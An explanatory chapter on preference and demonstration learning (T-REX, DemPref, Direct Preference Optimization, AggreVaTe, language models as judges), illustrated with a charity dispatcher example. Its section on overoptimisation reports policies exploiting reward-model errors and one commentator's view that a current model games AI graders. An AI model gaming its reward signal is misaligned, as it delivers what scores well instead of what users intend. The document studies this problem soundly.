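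*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea in a method called T-REX. For each of eight Atari games, the researchers recorded 12 complete games played by a partly trained program and ranked them by final score. T-REX cut the recordings into short clips and treated a clip from a higher-scoring game as preferable to one from a lower-scoring game. It used the Bradley–Terry model to learn a reward from thousands of these pairs, and a new player then maximised that reward. The table compares the new player's scores with those of two methods that imitate the demonstrator.

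| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Behavioural cloning | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | **3,336** | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | **221** | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | **587** | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | **13,235** | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | **−2** | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | **32,346** | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | **747** | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | **1,033** | 88 | 370 |

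T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. Each figure comes from the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. The most striking result, in Q*bert, is also weak evidence that T-REX had learned the goal. The learned reward predicted the true scores poorly, but the player found a trick that no demonstration contained, repeatedly making an enemy jump off the edge. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner, and in Hero the player scored zero.

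Brown and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rank the recordings. The workers' majority judgments matched the true scores on 63% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. So the ranking doesn't have to be perfect, but the demonstrations must differ in quality, because the learner couldn't extrapolate from, for example, three equally good drives.

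Later research has tried to learn more from the same human effort. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that learning only from rankings of demonstrations doesn't use the fact that people would probably prefer those demonstrations to most other behaviour.

Another problem is that people usually have to answer new questions for every new task. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons from earlier tasks to learn what people tend to prefer, such as efficient movements and a stable grip, and then generates its own comparisons for the new task. On simulated robot tasks, it did at least as well as methods trained on human answers about the new task. It only works if the tasks are related, and the earlier answers would not include a preference specific to the new task.

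### One demonstration, then questions

Demonstrations and comparisons have nearly opposite weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, uses a demonstration to form a rough belief about the weights, then refines it with comparison questions. In simulations, one demonstration and ten questions worked as well as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task.

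Three demonstrations worked better than one for the moon lander and, early on, for the car. For the robot arm, where good demonstrations were harder to produce, three worked worse than one because they made the learner more confident in the wrong weights. Palan and colleagues also tried adding the demonstration to each question as a third option, which guaranteed that at least one option was reasonable. This helped most when the demonstration was poor, in which case ten such questions worked as well as about 20 ordinary ones in the moon-landing task.

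Fifteen people tested the method on a real robot arm, which had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Each person trained the arm twice, once with five demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparison questions. The researchers chose these numbers because a simulated user would have taught the robot about equally well either way. The real users, however, thought the robot that had also learned from comparisons did the task significantly better, and they preferred that system for future use.

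One reason was that many participants struggled to control the robot. Robots that learned only from demonstrations often gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, and some did not even reach for the target when the researchers moved the obstacle closer. However, participants did not find the combined system easier to use, partly because they had to wait about 45 seconds for each question.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking for demonstrations first provides at least as much information as asking for them last. The learner doesn't choose what the person demonstrates, so a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives. But the learner does choose its questions, and it can choose better ones if it already has a rough idea of the answer. In simulations where the learner could decide what to ask for, Jeon and colleagues also found that demonstrations were the best choice early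 on and comparisons were better later.

The proof assumes that the person would give the same demonstration at any time. That is doubtful for someone who is still working out what they want, like the volunteer at 412 Food Rescue who only settled on a view about large organisations while writing a rule. Making a few comparisons first might help such a person give a better demonstration.

Developers of language models commonly use the same order, training a model first on written examples and then on people's comparisons of its answers. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* warns that the second stage may lose information that only the demonstrations contained. It is also unclear how to include other evidence in this process, such as demonstrations of what not to do.

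### Asking about what the demonstration missed

A demonstration can be good in some respects and careless in others, because people can't pay attention to everything at once. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but not notice how close it comes to a person. A learner that starts from this demonstration misjudges how much distance from the person matters, and must use its first questions to correct that error.

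*Asking Smarter Questions* tries to avoid this by dividing the features into three groups. The learner keeps what the demonstrations showed about the features they handled well. For neglected features, it discards what the demonstrations suggested and starts again. It assumes irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, have weights close to zero. The method uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to identify the neglected features and a language model to identify the irrelevant ones.

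This starting belief is called an *informed prior*. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the learner automatically asks about trajectories that differ in them. It can also add an explanation telling the person which feature to focus on.

In simulations, the informed prior improved the learned behaviour by 13% after five questions, compared with taking the demonstrations at face value. Twelve people then each worked on the coffee task with and without the informed prior, and with and without explanations, answering 20 questions in each of the four combinations. The prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly and by about the same amount. Together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest.

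Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, but participants did not significantly prefer to have them. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors". The simulations suggest this is a real problem. When only one feature needed attention, the explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the results got worse. The answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others.

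The study tested the method under favourable conditions. A program produced the careless demonstrations, the learner knew exactly which feature they neglected, and the researchers told participants what the robot should do. An expert with their own goals might neglect a feature because it doesn't matter to them.

*Asking Smarter Questions* also compares how much effort the two methods take. In an earlier study, 12 other people had guided a robot's arm by hand to correct its behaviour. Both groups rated their workload from 0 to 100.

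| | Guiding the arm by hand | Answering questions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 31.7 | 3.8 |
| Overall workload | 24.2 | 17.4 |
| Overall workload without physical demand | 22.7 | 20.1 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant. Answering questions is clearly less physically demanding than demonstrating, but it may take just as much thought. A dispatcher wouldn't get even the physical advantage, because the demonstrations are deliveries the dispatcher had to arrange anyway.

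A charity could therefore use its records to learn about the factors dispatchers handle carefully, and ask comparison questions about the rest. If busy dispatchers watch driving times but lose track of who has waited longest, most of the questions should be about waiting times.

### Which to ask for

The best choice depends mainly on how well the expert performs the task and how much the learner already knows about good behaviour.

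| Situation | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| The expert performs the task well, and records of it already exist | Demonstrations first, then comparisons where the records are unclear |
| Almost all random behaviour is bad, as with routes for a van | One good demonstration, then comparisons |
| The expert can judge the result but can't produce it | Comparisons |
| The expert wants the system to behave differently from how they behave themselves | Comparisons |
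| The system should outperform the expert | A ranking of demonstrations that differ in quality, or comparisons of the system's own attempts |
| Nobody knows which options the expert considered | Comparisons, or new records that list the options |
| The system will have to work in unfamiliar places | Either kind of feedback, but from several different environments |

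## Is a learned reward model needed between the answers and the behaviour?

A learner can use an expert's comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a function that predicts how the expert would value any option, and then train a policy to score well on it. The dispatcher's formula with an estimated v is a very small reward model. The learner can also skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly until it agrees with the expert's answers. Both methods work, and which is better depends largely on whether good results are easier to recognise than to produce.

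### What a reward model is for

Training a policy takes far more judgements than a person can give. If a program tries out 100,000 monthly delivery plans, the dispatcher can't compare them all, but a reward model fitted to a few hundred answers can score every one.

The reward model also remains useful when the policy has to change. If the charity buys a second van, it needs new routes, but the dispatcher's view of long waits is probably the same, so the charity can train a new policy with the old reward model. People can also test a reward model before anything acts on it. They can check how it scores a plan that everyone agrees is terrible, much as Knox and colleagues did with the crashed car and the parked one.

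Reusing a learned reward model has limits because comparisons don't fully determine a reward function. For example, an unintended bonus for loading bread may do no harm in a problem with one van but give misleading rewards when there are two.

### How a policy exploits the model's errors

The policy searches for whatever scores highest, which may be one of the model's mistakes. Suppose a reward model scores monthly plans and is exactly right about all but one in 200. The flawed plans send bread to organisations that have closed. Closures aren't among the model's features, so it ranks these plans above all others, although their true value is −10. The true values of the other plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A program generates some plans at random and picks the one with the highest score:

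| Plans generated | Chance of picking a flawed plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | About 0 |
| 10 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 39% | −2.4 |
| 1,000 | 99% | −9.9 |

A short search improves the result, but a long one almost always ends in a flawed plan, even though the model is correct on 99.5% of plans.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, called *overoptimisation*, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They would have needed a huge number of human judgements, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When the program picked the best of several answers, the large model's score followed the curve

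change in true score = D × (a − b × D)

Here a and b depend on the reward model, and D is the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. The true score is highest when D is a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and those trained on more data allowed more optimisation before the true score fell.

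The experiment is now old, and its "true" score came from another model, so it is better evidence of the general pattern of overoptimisation than of the point at which it begins in a current system. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied training in several rounds, each with new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round, but the gains in performance shrank too.

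New comparisons help because they cover the options that the policy currently favours. A dispatcher who sees the winning plan will notice at once that it serves a closed pantry, while thousands of questions about ordinary plans might never reveal the problem. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong player on a reward model that received no new answers. The player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

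Current systems may still have the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement.

### Leaving out the reward model

Another protection against overoptimisation is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer y, and π(y) the probability under the new policy. Two-stage training then maximises

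average reward − λ × KL divergence of π from π₀

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows with the reward r(y):

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this equation can be solved for the reward:

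r(y) = λ × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + λ × log Z

Z is practically impossible to calculate for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for any two answers to one question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

r(B) − r(A) = λ × [log(π(B) / π₀(B)) − log(π(A) / π₀(A))]

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. With its consistency set to 1,

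P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × [log(π(B) / π₀(B)) − log(π(A) / π₀(A))]))

Training adjusts the policy π to make the expert's choices as probable as possible. There is no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

The method still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so it has the same trouble with near-duplicates and careless clicks. It also leaves more undecided than two-stage training does. Suppose the dispatcher chooses the shelter over the pantry 80% of the time, and λ is 1. Both of these new policies fit that fact perfectly:

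| | Pantry | Shelter | After-school programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| New policy 1 | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| New policy 2 | 10% | 24% | 66% |

In policy 1, the shelter's probability doubles and the pantry's halves, so the ratio between them quadruples. In policy 2, both probabilities fall, but the ratio still quadruples. Most of the bread then goes to the programme, which no question mentioned. Two-stage training would choose policy 2 only if the reward model scored the programme highly, because the penalty covers every option and policy 2 is almost three times as far from the starting policy as policy 1. With three recipients, a few more comparisons would cover every pair, but a language model has far too many possible answers to compare them all.

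Direct training doesn't prevent overoptimisation either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that quality similarly rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

### When two stages are better than one

A reward model learned from the experts' answers can't add information to them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under ideal conditions, training a policy directly on the answers gives the same result as learning a reward model first, if every possible reward model corresponds to exactly one possible policy. In practice, though, learning a reward model first often works better.

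The explanation Swamy and colleagues find most convincing is that judging a result is often simpler than producing it. The dispatcher's formula has one unknown number, v, while a policy for routing vans may have thousands. A learner can use its questions to estimate v and leave the routes to a planner, whereas adjusting the routes directly means choosing among far more possible policies with the same few answers. Swamy and colleagues tested this idea on language models that summarise text. When the summaries were only two words long, and so hardly more difficult to write than to judge, the advantage of the more elaborate training disappeared.

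*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible result by theory alone. If the true reward depends on only a few of many features, two-stage training can need far fewer comparisons than direct training. But when the models are too limited, either method can do better. Two-stage training suffers if the reward model can't represent the expert's judgement, a problem direct training avoids.

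The differences in practice can be small. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that two-stage training beat Direct Preference Optimization by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks, while better preference data improved some results by up to 8%. A charity with limited time should probably focus on improving the questions rather than choosing the training method.

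### Asking about the next action

Direct Preference Optimization usually learns from previously collected answers. A learner can also request an answer about an action just before taking it. This approach grew out of imitation learning.

An older method called DAgger lets the learner act, asks the expert for the correct action in the situations the learner reaches, and trains the learner to agree with the expert. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) points out that DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad. If a car learning to drive near a cliff goes straight off the edge, the expert's choice from then on is to go straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that only counts disagreements might therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

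Their method, AggreVaTe, also takes the consequences into account. In the dispatcher's case, it would work like this:

1. The learner assigns donations until a randomly chosen moment in the week.
2. It tries one action, such as sending bread to the pantry.
3. The dispatcher takes over for the rest of the week.
4. Someone adds up the cost from the moment of that action onwards, which is the dispatcher's *cost-to-go*.
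5. The learner adds this example to all the earlier ones and trains a policy that picks actions with a low cost-to-go.

Ross and Bagnell prove that, with enough rounds and unlimited data in each round,

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T × ε

where T is the number of decisions. The number ε is the average extra cost-to-go per decision, compared with the best action each time, for the best policy the learner is able to represent. If a week has 20 donations and ε is half a minute, the learner's total is at most 10 minutes above the dispatcher's.

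The guarantee is weak if the expert is much more skilled than any policy the learner can represent. Ross and Bagnell describe a short, narrow road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. An expert who can handle the narrow road has a low cost-to-go there, so the learner takes it too and eventually falls off, although it could have managed the safe road.

AggreVaTe also needs numbers. The expert has to estimate the cost-to-go or finish the task so that someone can measure it with a cost function. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for these numbers. Its learner queries the expert only when it is uncertain, and only about which of two actions is better.

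To decide whether to ask, the learner keeps every preference function that fits the answers so far reasonably well and works out the best action under each. If the best action is the same under all of them, it takes that action without asking. Otherwise it picks two of these actions and asks the expert to compare them. Suppose the learner knows that v is between 5 and 10, and the pantry, the shelter and the after-school programme from the first section all want bread. The shelter is best if v is below 8.5 and the programme is best above that, so the learner asks about those two and ignores the pantry. Once it knows that v is below 7.5, it sends the bread to the shelter without asking. Unlike the halving method, this method allows for some wrong answers before discarding a value of v.

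For T separate decisions, Sekhari and colleagues prove the following limits, apart from constant and logarithmic factors:

total regret ≤ the smaller of √T and d/Δ

number of questions ≤ the smaller of T and d²/Δ²

d measures how complicated the possible preference functions are, and Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other in any situation. If d is 2 and Δ is 0.1, then d²/Δ² is 400, however many donations arrive. If Δ is 0.01, it is 40,000, and a charity with 10,000 donations isn't guaranteed to save any questions. Two recipients with nearly equal scores are enough to make Δ tiny, even though choosing the wrong one hardly matters.

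The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The expert's true preference function is among those the learner considers.
- Preferences are transitive, and swapping the two options only reverses the sign of the preference.
- The learner knows how the strength of a preference affects the probability of each answer, for example through the Bradley–Terry formula.
- A prediction method is available whose total error grows more slowly than the number of questions.

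For tasks with many steps, the method also assumes that the expert prefers whichever action would lead to the higher total reward if the expert took every later action. This is demanding, because the expert has to foresee the consequences of both actions. But it lets the learner compare its results with the expert's own performance, and sometimes do better. For example, a dispatcher in a hurry may send bread to the pantry out of habit but pick the shelter when asked to compare the two, and a learner that asks can follow the better judgement. According to Sekhari and colleagues, earlier methods needed both the expert's actions and a reward signal to outperform the expert in this way.

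The method still uses something like a reward model, since it learns a function that predicts which actions the expert prefers. But it doesn't need a separate stage in which a policy searches for high scores from that function, so the policy has fewer opportunities to exploit its errors.

### Can a language model answer for the expert?

All these methods need an expert's time, and a general-purpose language model would be a much cheaper judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well such models predict the judgement of AI safety researchers. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by a language model, on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

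The researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, Baig and colleagues found that one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. After the discussions, the figure was 49% overall and 68% among judgements that researchers called "strong". The final test uses 92 pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. The estimated agreement between people on these pairs is 77%, assuming that a different person scores each proposal. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

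The best language model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the worst agreed on 41%. A model that guesses would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 such tests, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

Baig and colleagues found two causes for the models' errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. It scored 48% at the lowest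 reasoning effort and 60% at the highest. Comparing proposals side by side barely helped, since it still reached 58% when it scored each proposal separately.

One commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about 10 minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web. This is a fair reason not to treat 60% and 77% as fixed limits. The labels also record what researchers thought of the proposals, not how the research would have turned out.

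An older test using chemists' preferences gave a similar result. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, gave language models 1,000 of the pairs of molecules that the Novartis chemists had judged. The models often did no better than guessing at which molecule the chemists preferred, although the leading model, o1-preview, answered almost twice as many general chemistry questions correctly as the best human in the study. Those models are long out of date, so the test is poor evidence about current ones, but it does show that knowing more chemistry than the chemists wasn't enough to predict their choices. The small network that Novartis trained on its own chemists' answers did better. Mirza and colleagues suggest training language models on such preferences too.

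Models do much better when they are judged by results rather than by experts. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design a series of experiments. The best expert used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time for experiments (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the best model, Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same score. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading researcher's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

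In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found a gap between language models and researchers in choosing what to work on. They had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on papers available in 2025, and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. However, a proposal that differs from what researchers published isn't necessarily worse.

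A charity that wants a language model to answer in its dispatcher's place can test the model on dispatcher answers it hasn't seen. In the earlier example with recipients A and B, the dispatcher picks B 88% of the time, so even a perfect model of the dispatcher would match only 88% of the answers to that question, and the target should be below 100%. Some of the test questions should use the plans that the trained policy is most likely to choose, because a model can match the dispatcher's answers about ordinary plans and still approve one that sends bread to a closed pantry.
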